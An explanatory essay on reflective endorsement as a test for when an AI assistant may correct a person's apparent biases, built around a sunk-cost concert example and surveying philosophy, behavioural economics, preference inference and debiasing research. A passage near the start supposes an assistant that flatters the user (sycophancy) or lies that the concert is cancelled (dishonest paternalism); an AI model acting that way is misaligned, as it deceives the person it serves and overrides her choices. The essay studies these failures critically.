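# Reflective endorsement as a test for which human biases an AI may correct

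## What the test says and where it comes from

Reflective endorsement is a person's agreement with a judgment, or with a correction to it, after seeing the relevant facts and reasons and having time to think. Under one proposal, an AI that advises people or acts for them may correct an apparent error in someone's judgment only if that person would agree, after such reflection, that it was an error. The proposal builds on ideas from moral philosophy, decision theory and the economics of public policy.

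An example shows why anyone would want such a condition. A woman paid $100 for a concert ticket two weeks ago. On the day of the concert she has a heavy cold and would rather stay in bed. She tells the AI assistant that manages her calendar to keep the evening clear and order a taxi, because the venue gives no refunds and the money would otherwise go to waste. Economics textbooks warn against this as the sunk-cost fallacy, which means letting money that can't be recovered influence a present decision. The $100 is gone whether she goes or not, and she has already said she would enjoy the evening more at home.

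The philosopher Ryan Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), gives a way to check whether the concert-goer is going because of the money she spent. Suppose she had found the ticket in the street and everything else were the same. If she would then stay home, she is honouring a sunk cost. This doesn't settle whether she is making a mistake, and Doody uses two versions of a similar story about an opera ticket to show why. In one, the buyer only wanted the option of going if she felt like it on the night. In the other, she knows she will never go to the opera unless she makes herself, wants to become a person who does, and buys the ticket to force her future self to go whether she feels like it or not. A concert-goer of the second kind is carrying out a plan, although few people who commit themselves in this way intend to go even with a heavy cold.

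People also have humbler reasons to honour sunk costs. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, points out that someone who knows she will feel bad all evening about the wasted money may do well to go simply to avoid that feeling. IESE Insight's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* reports an argument by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie that people often have no settled preference between two options, and that sticking with the choice they made then gives their lives some stability. The assistant receives the same instruction in all these cases.

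It could order the taxi and praise her thrift. That would be sycophancy, telling people what pleases them. It could also decide that sick people belong in bed and claim that the concert is off, which would be dishonest paternalism. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, call the two "mirror images". In sycophancy a system deceives people to win their approval, and in paternalism it deceives them to get a good outcome. They propose a strict rule of honesty, which forbids the lie about the concert. An honest assistant must still decide how hard to push against a choice that she might not defend on a second look. Reflective endorsement is appealing here because it judges error by what she would endorse on reflection, rather than by her first impulse or the AI's own idea of a good life. Anthropic applies the same idea to reliance on AI in the constitution it published for its Claude models in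 January 2026. Under that constitution, Claude should not foster reliance on itself that is against a person's interest, and the acceptable forms of reliance are those the person "would endorse on reflection".

### Terms and steps

A norm is the standard someone uses to flag a judgment as a possible error. It may be a known fact, a rule of logic or probability, or a choice axiom, which is a general rule of consistent choice. Under the axiom of transitivity, for example, whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A judgment that departs from a norm is an apparent error until somebody settles whether the person would call it a mistake. Psychologists call it a bias when people's departures from a norm tend to run in one direction. Debiasing is any method meant to reduce such an error, whether by training, advice, prompts or a redesigned choice. An assistant that tells the ticket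 holder her money is gone either way, or asks whether she has considered this, leaves the decision with her. Acting on the corrected judgment instead of the one she expressed, for instance by cancelling the taxi, is an override.

With these terms the test runs as follows.

1. The assistant flags an apparent error. Going out with a cold breaks no rule of rational choice, so it can do this only because she gave the wasted money as her reason.
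2. It offers a correction: the $100 is lost on either course, and she might ask herself what she would do with a free ticket.
3. She reflects, with enough time to find a better reason for going if she has one.
4. The assistant records her verdict. If she gives up the departure from the norm, it was a mistake. If she keeps it and rejects the norm, it was an intentional violation.
5. The assistant acts on the verdict. After an intentional violation, the taxi comes.

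The fourth step does not always give a clear result. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on choices between lotteries, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They count the violation of an axiom as a mistake only if the participant both changes the choices and ends up in favour of the axiom. They count it as intentional only if she keeps violating the axiom and declines to endorse it. People can fit neither category. The ticket holder, for example, might change her plan and stay home tonight but still insist that one ought to use what one has paid for.

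The words "only if" in the test make endorsement a necessary condition, so her original instruction stands where the verdict is mixed or missing. A clear verdict of "mistake" permits a correction but doesn't determine what form it takes, so the assistant might cancel the taxi itself or leave that to her.

### Three versions

So far the ticket holder has been awake and willing to talk. The assistant can therefore use the version of the test called actual endorsement now, in which it asks her and she answers after thinking about it. Another version, advance consent, applies if she told the assistant a month earlier to stop her the next time she tries to go out ill just because she has paid for something. If she is asleep when the taxi firm wants a confirmation, and has left no instruction about such evenings, the assistant has to guess what she would say, which is called predicted endorsement.

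Advance consent suits people who know their own weak spots. In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. Ted quits after his government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, and he is glad. He wanted help beforehand and approves of it afterwards, so he would give the same answer whenever he was asked. Such people may be common. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 70 percent agreed that they had some issue with self-control, large or small. He calls this a preliminary test, and it does not measure consent, because people can admit that they eat or spend too much without authorising an assistant to step in on a particular day.

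Predicted endorsement raises a harder problem, because someone has to decide which verdict to predict. It could be the one the ticket holder would give, feverish and cross, if the assistant woke her, or it could be her idealised endorsement, the verdict she would give under better conditions than any actual reflection offers, such as full information. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and asks whether an AI should help him get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the facts. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) observes that many fields define a person's interest in the second way, as what she would prefer with rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. But these requirements are themselves preferences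 about how to form preferences. A person might care more about spontaneity than about full information, and an assistant that goes by her predicted fully informed verdict overrules that preference.

The guess about what a person would endorse is also open to abuse. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) discuss whether developers should correct for behavioural effects in the human feedback they use to align AI systems. Such a correction presupposes "true" values behind the distorted answers, and they ask whether those values correspond to anything real and whether someone could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Asking the person directly partly guards against this abuse, but predicting their endorsement instead removes that safeguard.

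### Where the idea comes from

In a 1971 essay on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. Pomona College's course notes on the essay define a first-order desire as a desire to do something, a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire, and a second-order volition as the more specific wish that a particular desire actually move one to act. A doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients has a second-order desire but no such volition, since he does not want to take the drug. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants his craving not to move him to act. Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has no view about which of its desires should move it to act.

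If the ticket holder wishes that the thought of wasted money didn't influence her, she resembles the unwilling addict, and an assistant that talks her out of the concert is taking her side, which it would not be if she were proud of never wasting anything. The course notes also raise two doubts. The first is why the test should stop at second-order desires, when a person can have views about those as well. The second is whether second-order desires are always what someone really wants. The ticket holder may have picked up her wish to ignore sunk costs from a business course, and her stubbornness about tickets may be more authentic.

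Christine Korsgaard established "reflective endorsement" as the name of a philosophical method in *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992. She asks what gives moral claims their authority. On the view she traces to David Hume and Bernard Williams, people examine their own moral dispositions, learn where these come from, and ask whether they are still glad to have them, rather than discovering moral facts. Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant in applying the question to every impulse. A person who feels a strong desire steps back and asks whether it is really a reason to act. If the desire survives this scrutiny, it is a reason, so Korsgaard writes that "reason" "means reflective success".

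Korsgaard gives the example of a lawyer who finds a late will that would send a dead client's money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer would disapprove of herself for suppressing it. But she believes this disapproval rests on a general rule that unjust acts usually do harm. She also believes that this secret act would do only good, so on reflection her disapproval starts to look unfounded. Korsgaard then asks why the lawyer should stop there, since she can question the pull of usefulness in the same way. "Use what you have paid for" may be a similar rule, sensible over a lifetime but easy to argue away on any given evening. If so, the verdict an assistant gets will depend partly on where the reflection happened to stop.

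Korsgaard's agent examines herself. In *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010), the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa adds a second person, who explains the agent's behavior to her. His definition is the closest ancestor of the test for AI. A way of behaving is rational for a given person if she does not wish to change it when a theorist shows her an analysis of it. The statistician Leonard Savage had done something similar in the 1950s, when he corrected one of his own choices after seeing that it violated his theory. Gilboa does not allow the analysis to contain new facts. A gambler who regrets a bet after losing it may still have been rational, but a person who regrets her choices only because a theorist shows her that her preferences are circular was not. His definition is therefore narrower than reflective endorsement, which covers facts as well as reasons. The smoker with the false belief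 about his health is not irrational in Gilboa's sense, though he might well welcome the correction.

Gilboa wants the definition to guide theorists. If people who break an axiom regret it once they understand it, then teaching the axiom helps them make decisions that they themselves consider better. If they feel no regret and keep breaking it, the theory has failed as advice and theorists should change it. He acknowledges that the definition gives an odd result when a theorist explains an axiom to two people who both broke it, and one understands and wants to change her choice while the other cannot follow. By the definition, the first was irrational and the second rational. An AI that records a refusal has the same problem, because the person may have refused for a considered reason or because the explanation failed.

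Gilboa and several co-authors later split the notion in two. They call a decision objectively rational when the arguments for it would convince every reasonable person, and subjectively rational when no argument would convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Going to the concert with a heavy cold probably fails the objective standard but may well pass the subjective one, which is the one that matters for the test.

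Richard Thaler and Sunstein brought a related standard into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a device, such as a reminder, a warning or a default setting, that steers people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They say its aim is to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". In a 2016 paper on whether people want nudges towards healthy lifestyles, the economist Robert Sugden stresses that the judge is the person being nudged, not the planner. He also doubts that people contain an inner rational self whose judgment a planner could consult. Sunstein's favourite comparison is a GPS device, which takes the destination from the driver and corrects only the route. He accepts that this is paternalism, but about means and not ends, and he concedes that the line between the two is sometimes hard to draw. In the concert example, going is a bad means if the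 ticket holder's end is a pleasant evening, but it is close to being the end itself if she wants to waste nothing.

Gilboa and Sunstein also treat the person's verdict differently. For Gilboa, her verdict after hearing the analysis settles whether she was rational. Sunstein is ultimately concerned with welfare, and treats people's own judgments as good but imperfect evidence of it, which other evidence could in principle outweigh. An AI that follows Gilboa must therefore stop when she gives a sincere and informed "no", while one that follows Sunstein has some room to consider whether she is wrong about what is good for her.

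People sometimes approve of whichever option they are given, as Sunstein's own examples show. An employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. Had the employer instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked that one just as well. Her approval comes from the default, so the employer cannot use it to decide which default to set. Sunstein replies that the criterion still excludes plans she would dislike, and that to choose among the rest, the employer needs to look directly at people's welfare or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. The ticket holder could easily be in Mary's position. If the assistant talks her into staying home, she may wake up rested and thank it. If it sends the taxi, she may come back happy and sure that she was right to go.

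## Telling an error from a preference

When an assistant flags something as an error, the flag deserves more trust if the norm behind it is hard for anyone to reject than if the norm binds only people who accept it. The less secure the norm, the more the assistant has to rely on the person's own verdict about whether they made an error.

### From facts to personal standards

Checkable facts are the hardest norms to dispute. Suppose the ticket holder believes that the venue gives no refunds, while its website offers one until noon. She is wrong whether or not she agrees. Her endorsement shows only whether the fact matters to her choice, since she may want to go anyway. In economics, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, similarly treat a misunderstanding as a reason not to rely on a choice, but they do not infer that the person picked the wrong option.

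An answer can also seem to break a rule of logic or probability. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) opens with a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. They then judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second option. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and rejecting the rule doesn't change that. But a person who picked it may reply that she took the first option to mean a bank teller who is not active in the movement, and on that reading her answer may be correct. Her verdict on her own answer shows whether the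 rule applied to the question she had in mind.

Consistency of choice is easier to dispute. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, some of them take $100 immediately rather than wait a day for $110. The two choices are inconsistent, but this alone does not show which one to change. Someone might regret her impatience on the day, or decide that her earlier plan was too strict. She might also stand by both choices and deny that her preferences have to stay the same for a month. A test of endorsement therefore has to establish both whether she made a mistake and which choice was the mistake, which is why some experiments show people their inconsistent choices and let them revise.

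Moral and personal standards are the most open to dispute. Bernheim and colleagues discuss the claim that people who consume a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. An analyst might find that these people never think about their health, or that they have false beliefs about the risks. Either would be a problem with what they notice or know. But if someone knows all the consequences and still finds the drinks worth it, no further evidence can prove her wrong. Her choice is a mistake only if it breaks a standard she herself holds.

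A single bias can involve several of these norms. The ticket holder makes an error of fact if she thinks going will bring her money back. She is arguably inconsistent if she would go with a ticket she had bought but stay home with one she had found. If she simply hates waste, the only norm left is a personal one about how much waste should matter.

Automatic bias detectors tend not to make these distinctions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers train a language model towards the preferred ones. The standard method assumes that all comparisons are equally reliable. Horter and colleagues instead use a second language model to estimate how likely it is that the preferred answer reflects a bias, and give suspect comparisons less weight. One of their datasets has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, among them sunk costs,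 the gambler's fallacy and the error in the Linda problem. Every question has one correct answer, including those on sunk costs.

By that standard the detector works well. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased answer on 98 percent of the 205 questions. The researchers also trained a model on a much larger collection, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. This model still gave the approved answer 68 percent of the time, against under 2 percent for a model trained on the same labels with fixed weights. But the researchers generated these labels themselves, so no one could defend a sunk cost. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is good for the Linda problem but weaker for sunk costs, because experiments can show that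 people count sunk costs but not that people are wrong to mind waste.

### Why behaviour does not settle it

An assistant that tries to avoid contestable norms cannot work out what the ticket holder wants just by watching her, however long it watches. It would need further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their result applies to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from their behaviour.

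Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour using a reward function and a planner, both hidden from the observer. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Together they produce her policy, which is what she would do in each situation. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add no information.

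Two concert-goers can have the same policy even though one hates waste and plans well, while the other wants comfort and plans badly because she adds a bonus to anything she has already paid for. In an invented example, an evening at home is worth 0.5 to each of them and the concert itself is worth 0.2. Using a ticket she has paid for is worth another 0.8 to the first woman. It is worth nothing to the second, but she acts as if it were worth 0.8.

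| | Stay home | Go with a ticket she bought | Go with a ticket she found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hates waste, plans well: value to her | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wants comfort, plans badly: value to her | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wants comfort, plans badly: value she acts on | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Both women would go if they had bought the ticket and stay home if they had found it. Their answers to Doody's question about a found ticket show that each honours a sunk cost, but not how the two women differ. The assistant should send the first woman a taxi and suggest that the second stay in bed.

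Many more pairs of reward function and planner fit the person's behaviour. Any reward function can be combined with a planner that ignores it and outputs what she actually does. This pair predicts her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour rules out no reward function. The consequences could be serious for an AI that acts on her behalf. Whatever the AI does, under some reward function it loses at least half of the largest loss possible for any conduct under any reward function.

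Scientists often deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that this does not help. Consider three absurd pairs:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner is a fixed list of what she does.
- She wants, at every moment, exactly to do what she does, and always picks the action with the highest reward.
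- She wants the exact opposite of what she does, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

A programmer who has the person's policy can write any of these with a few extra lines of code. A few lines are also enough to recover the policy from any pair that fits, including the true one, by running the planner on the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy, and since the absurd pairs are at most slightly longer than it, they are among the simplest explanations available.

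Behaviour that fits a woman who seeks comfort and plans fairly well also fits a woman who seeks discomfort and plans fairly badly, tending to choose the opposite of what would achieve her aim. The second explanation is about as simple as the first. If the first is correct, an AI that adopted the second would work against everything she wants.

The true pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because its planner has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer, and they give arguments for this but no proof. Their results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design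 a language in which the true pair is the shortest.

People nevertheless constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI also needs such assumptions to tell an error from a preference.

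One candidate test is reflective endorsement, which treats what a person endorses after reflection as evidence of her reward function and what she rejects as part of her planner. If the ticket holder is told that the money is gone either way and calls herself silly, the 0.8 is part of her planner, but if she says that she can't bear waste, it is part of her reward function.

Giving a verdict is also behaviour, and a sufficiently odd planner could produce any verdict from any reward function. Treating the verdict as authoritative is therefore an assumption too, and Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it is safe. People's judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and their accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. People are also partly blind to their own biases, and an experimenter's argument can reverse their view of which choice was rational. These findings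 do not rule out endorsement, because every alternative also needs an assumption.

One alternative is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is better. She makes the same move in either case, but her reasoning differs. The ticket holder's remark about wasted money gives some evidence of how they reasoned, but either concert-goer in the table could have made it.

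### Learning biases from data

In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built particular biases into their models, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards disproportionate weight. They then inferred a person's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann report that this work also showed that a model goes wrong when it treats every departure from the best choice as a random slip. Such a model would infer that somebody who gives in to the same temptation every day prefers to do so.

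This approach requires researchers to pick the right bias, because an AI adviser that identifies the wrong one may be worse than one that identifies none. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, which is the planning fallacy. A system that looks for hyperbolic discounting instead may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. The researchers joke that it would then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

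Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network and simulated people. They still had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to either know what the person wanted in some tasks or assume that the person plans nearly optimally. Learning the planner worked better than relying on a wrong assumption about it, but the network's own inaccuracies outweighed this gain.

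Biases can also help an observer infer what someone wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compare two drivers in a simulation. A far-sighted driver behaves the same whether or not she cares much about speed, so her driving reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so an observer who knows she is short-sighted can infer her preference. But when the observer wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random slips, the inferences could be worse than if the observer had ignored her behaviour altogether. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they needed to know the true preferences to score the inferences, and nobody has an independent record of what real people want.

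In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to ignore traffic cones, ice and parked cars, then estimated those tendencies from 125 short drives each. Hitting a parked car carried ten times the penalty of hitting a cone and ended the drive, and the tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to estimate. The simulated drivers plan what to attend to, so they usually notice a major danger despite the bias, and the bias rarely shows in their driving. For the same reason, an assistant that learns from everyday behaviour may be worst at detecting the biases with the most serious consequences.

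Assuming that people are rational can still be good enough in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The survey finds that economists and machine-learning researchers independently developed similar methods and ran into the same problem, which is that many reward functions fit the same choices. Both fields usually assume that people choose rationally. Someone who is still learning a task breaks this assumption without having any lasting bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can infer such a person's preferences with guarantees in some settings but not in others.

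*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a user's bias can look the same as a difference in her environment. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and the AI sees only her choices. Suppose one option succeeds 80 percent of the time, but the user registers only half of those successes. She will treat it as an unbiased user would treat an option that succeeds 40 percent of the time. If she does this with every option, her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options succeed half as often, however long the AI watches. In simulations, programs that tried to tell such users apart did no better than chance.

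An AI can sometimes detect a bias through active testing when observation alone fails. Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which a user discounts failures of an option she already trusts. If the AI makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it, while a biased one keeps returning to it. In simulations, the two kinds of user became about 90 percent distinguishable after 16 to 27 rounds. But the same test can't detect the user who misses half of her successes. Biechy and colleagues also note that 16 forced failures in a row would drive real people away, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes.

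A similar honest test is to tell the ticket holder that her money is gone either way, and then ask what she would do with a free ticket. Her answer may reveal something that her calendar never would. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the policy in their proof already includes what a person would do under every possible test. Biechy and colleagues' test succeeds because they specified in advance which kinds of user might exist.

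### How economists look for improvable choices

Economists need to spot errors because a government that taxes sugary drinks for the drinkers' own good should first know which of their choices reflect what they value. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect skill at pursuing them would choose differently. The analyst sets aside the choices that some method flags as improvable and infers the person's values from the rest. Wrongly flagging a choice is worse than missing an error, because a planner may use the mistaken flag to overrule a free choice, while another method may still catch the missed error.

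Experiments with more than 4,000 people compared three methods for telling errors from preferences. In a typical task, participants chose between $23 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $30. A related task cut both chances to a fifth, leaving a 20 percent chance of $23 or a 16 percent chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, anyone who takes the safer option in the first task should also take it in the second. Yet in the main experiment people took the safer option 74 percent of the time in tasks of the first kind, and 15 percentage points less often in tasks of the second. Economists call this shift the common ratio effect. The high share of safe choices is also puzzling, because the average payoffs favoured the safe option only half the time. The three methods test whether these two patterns are errors.

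Characterization assessment tests whether people understand the facts. Participants filled in a table of probabilities and payments for each option before choosing. Those who filled it in correctly showed both patterns more strongly than those who made errors, so on this evidence neither pattern comes from misunderstanding.

The decision confidence method treats a choice as suspect if the person reports little confidence in it. Here the unsure participants departed from the two usual patterns. They took the safe option only 43 percent of the time, against 78 percent for the others, and their common ratio effect was reversed. The method therefore implies that people who avoid these patterns are in error.

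Pattern matching tests whether people behave the same way in a task with a right answer. Bernheim and colleagues replaced each gamble with a sum, so that an 80 percent chance of $30 became a certain payment of 0.8 × $30. Participants then only had to choose the larger amount. They still chose the option that corresponded to the safe one 64 percent of the time, when the correct rate was 50 percent. They also showed a version of the common ratio effect. This implies that both patterns are errors.

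An assistant advising a cautious investor would therefore leave her alone under the first method, flag her bolder neighbour under the second, and flag her under the third. Bernheim and colleagues traced much of this conflict to flaws in the second and third methods. In a follow-up with 600 people, participants explained why they had low confidence in their choices about gambles. In only 22 percent of cases, a top-rated reason implied that they might have chosen badly. In half the cases, a top-rated reason was that the option they had picked was risky. A more precisely worded question raised the 22 percent to 38 percent. Similarly, a user who answers "Not really" when an assistant asks "Are you sure?" may mean that the choice was a mistake or only that it was risky.

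A different confusion distorted the results of pattern matching, because many participants mistook the sums for gambles. In choices where their tables showed they had recognised that there was no risk, the share of "safe" picks fell to 53 percent and the pattern resembling the common ratio effect almost disappeared. Checking facts was the most reliable of the three methods, but it still missed about a quarter of the wrong answers in the tasks with sums. It also requires the analyst to know which facts matter to a person, and these differ between people.

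### Shortcuts that make sense

Some apparent errors may be good decisions once we account for the effort of thinking. This is the central idea of resource rationality, which judges a way of deciding by its results minus the mental effort it takes. Banerjee and colleagues build this idea into their simulated drivers. A driver who wants to overtake on a highway needs to track the car in front and the car in the passing lane, but not a third car parked at the roadside. Ignoring the parked car takes less attention and does not make her plan worse.

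Ecological rationality, an idea associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, judges a rule of thumb by how well it fits the environment where people use it. In another of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota looks out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may have learned to ignore it. Both habits are reasonable at home, but ignoring ice becomes dangerous on a winter trip north. Applying the norm "always watch for ice" would mean flagging the Californian every day of the year, though this would be useful on very few days.

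One could try to explain away most biases as the best use of limited minds in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the details seem extremely difficult to work out, and that the argument assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's, which they do not.

Bernheim and colleagues reply more modestly that a shortcut that is optimal for someone with limited time is not a mistake, but that someone with better tools could still choose better for her. They therefore speak of improvable choices rather than mistakes. For example, an AI that compares forty phone contracts in a second can improve on the choice of a customer who sensibly stopped after three. Horter and colleagues similarly argue that language models have no need to inherit human shortcuts, because they do not face the limits on time and resources that make those shortcuts useful to people.

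This is a good reason to offer the customer help, but not to tell her that she reasoned badly. She would still have to spend time reading the recommendation and deciding whether to trust it. An assistant that wants her endorsement should ask whether she would like a different contract, which is a separate question from whether she should have looked at more of them. Similarly, the Californian on an icy road would probably welcome a warning, but would still be right to ignore ice once home.

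## What debiasing achieves, and what AI advice adds

After flagging an apparent error, the assistant has to offer a correction. It could tell the ticket holder that her money is gone either way, ask her for reasons to stay in bed, or change its settings so that no taxi comes unless she confirms twice. These methods require different amounts of thought from her, which matters for the test because she can't endorse a correction on reflection if she never thought about it.

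### Ways to correct a judgment

The simplest debiasing method is to warn people about a bias and tell them which way it skews their judgment. Warnings are easy to give, but people who can define a bias often still show it. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviews the research and notes that abstract teaching about biases has not been enough to reduce them.

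Incentives reward people for deciding well. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of success and failure. When school cafeterias halved the price of fresh fruit, they sold four times as much. When Israeli daycare centres introduced a small fine for parents who came late, more parents came late, because the fine turned rudeness into a service they could pay for. Rewards can also make a bias worse if people try harder without knowing how their judgment goes wrong. Paying the ticket holder to stay home would give her a new reason to stay, but it wouldn't show whether her old reason for going was a mistake.

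Another method, which psychologists call "consider the opposite", is to ask people why their first answer might be wrong. It rests on the idea that people make a quick intuitive judgment, which they can then accept, correct or replace by thinking more slowly. The question draws their attention to considerations they tend to neglect when judging intuitively. This suits a test of endorsement well because people find the reasons themselves.

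Nudges are a further method, and some make a fact easier to see. Replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons per 100 miles, while going from 34 to 50 saves 0.94. People recognise more easily that the first change saves more fuel when labels give gallons per 100 miles. Almost anyone would endorse that correction. Other nudges bypass reasoning. University employees were 36 percent more likely to get a flu shot if they received an appointment they could cancel than if they received a link for booking one. Morewedge and colleagues argue that well-chosen defaults lead to outcomes people themselves prefer. But approval after the fact can prove little, as in Sunstein's example of Mary, who would have liked whichever health plan her employer picked.

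Morewedge and colleagues cite some evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking. If they do, correcting them might lead them to smoke more. An adviser who cares only about health would leave the error alone. The endorsement test would allow the correction if the smoker would want her beliefs to be accurate.

Finally, one can teach people to decide better on their own, through practice with feedback or simple rules of thumb. Researchers call such teaching a "boost" when it aims to build a skill that people can use or ignore.

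### Training with feedback

Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments on training to reduce bias, funded by a US intelligence research agency. The first covered three biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. The fundamental attribution error is explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation. The bias blind spot is seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers. The second experiment covered anchoring, in which an early piece of information pulls a later estimate towards it. It also covered the tendencies to judge how likely something is by how typical it looks and to assume that other people think and feel as one does.

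About 240 people completed the laboratory part of each experiment. Some watched a 30-minute video that defined the biases, acted them out and suggested remedies. Others played a detective game for about an hour. In the first experiment, they searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions designed to bring out the biases. After each level, the game showed them how biased they had been, explained how to avoid the biases and gave them practice questions. All participants took a bias test before the training, immediately after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later.

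| Reduction in overall bias score | Game, immediately | Game, at follow-up | Video, immediately | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

Psychologists usually express such effects in standard deviations, and by convention call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the first experiment, the game's effect was 1.68 immediately afterwards and 1.11 after eight weeks, which Morewedge and colleagues class as large. The video's effect was 0.69 and then 0.66, which they class as medium. The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that players had not practised.

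People who watched the video learned to recognise the biases better than those who played the game. In the first experiment, their average score on a 100-point recognition test rose from 35 to 69, while the players' rose from 36 to 59. But the players' own bias fell much more. An assistant that explains the sunk-cost fallacy to the ticket holder may therefore teach her the term without changing her decision.

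Neither experiment had a group without training, so some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test again. Korteling and colleagues describe a later experiment that checked this by showing some people an unrelated video. Their bias also fell over eight weeks, but less than it did for people who had played the games. Korteling and colleagues disregard the anchoring results because answers to the anchoring questions agreed so poorly with one another.

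### From the game to a business case

Kahneman and other critics of training have argued that people correct their biases when something reminds them to, and that there are no such reminders in everyday life. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested this claim with business students in France. The students played the detective game in a computer laboratory and solved a case in one of their ordinary courses. Nobody told them the two were connected.

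The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student led a car-racing team and had to decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. The story and the prize money favoured racing. One graph showed engine failures at various temperatures and looked inconclusive. A second graph, with a different scale, showed the races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

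Even after training, most students made the wrong choice, which was to race. The share was 58.8 percent among the 182 who had already played the training game and 72.2 percent among the 108 who had not. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29 percent less likely to choose wrongly. The journal's abstract now gives a corrected figure of 19 percent, which matches the raw numbers, since the difference of 13.4 percentage points is 19 percent of 72.2.

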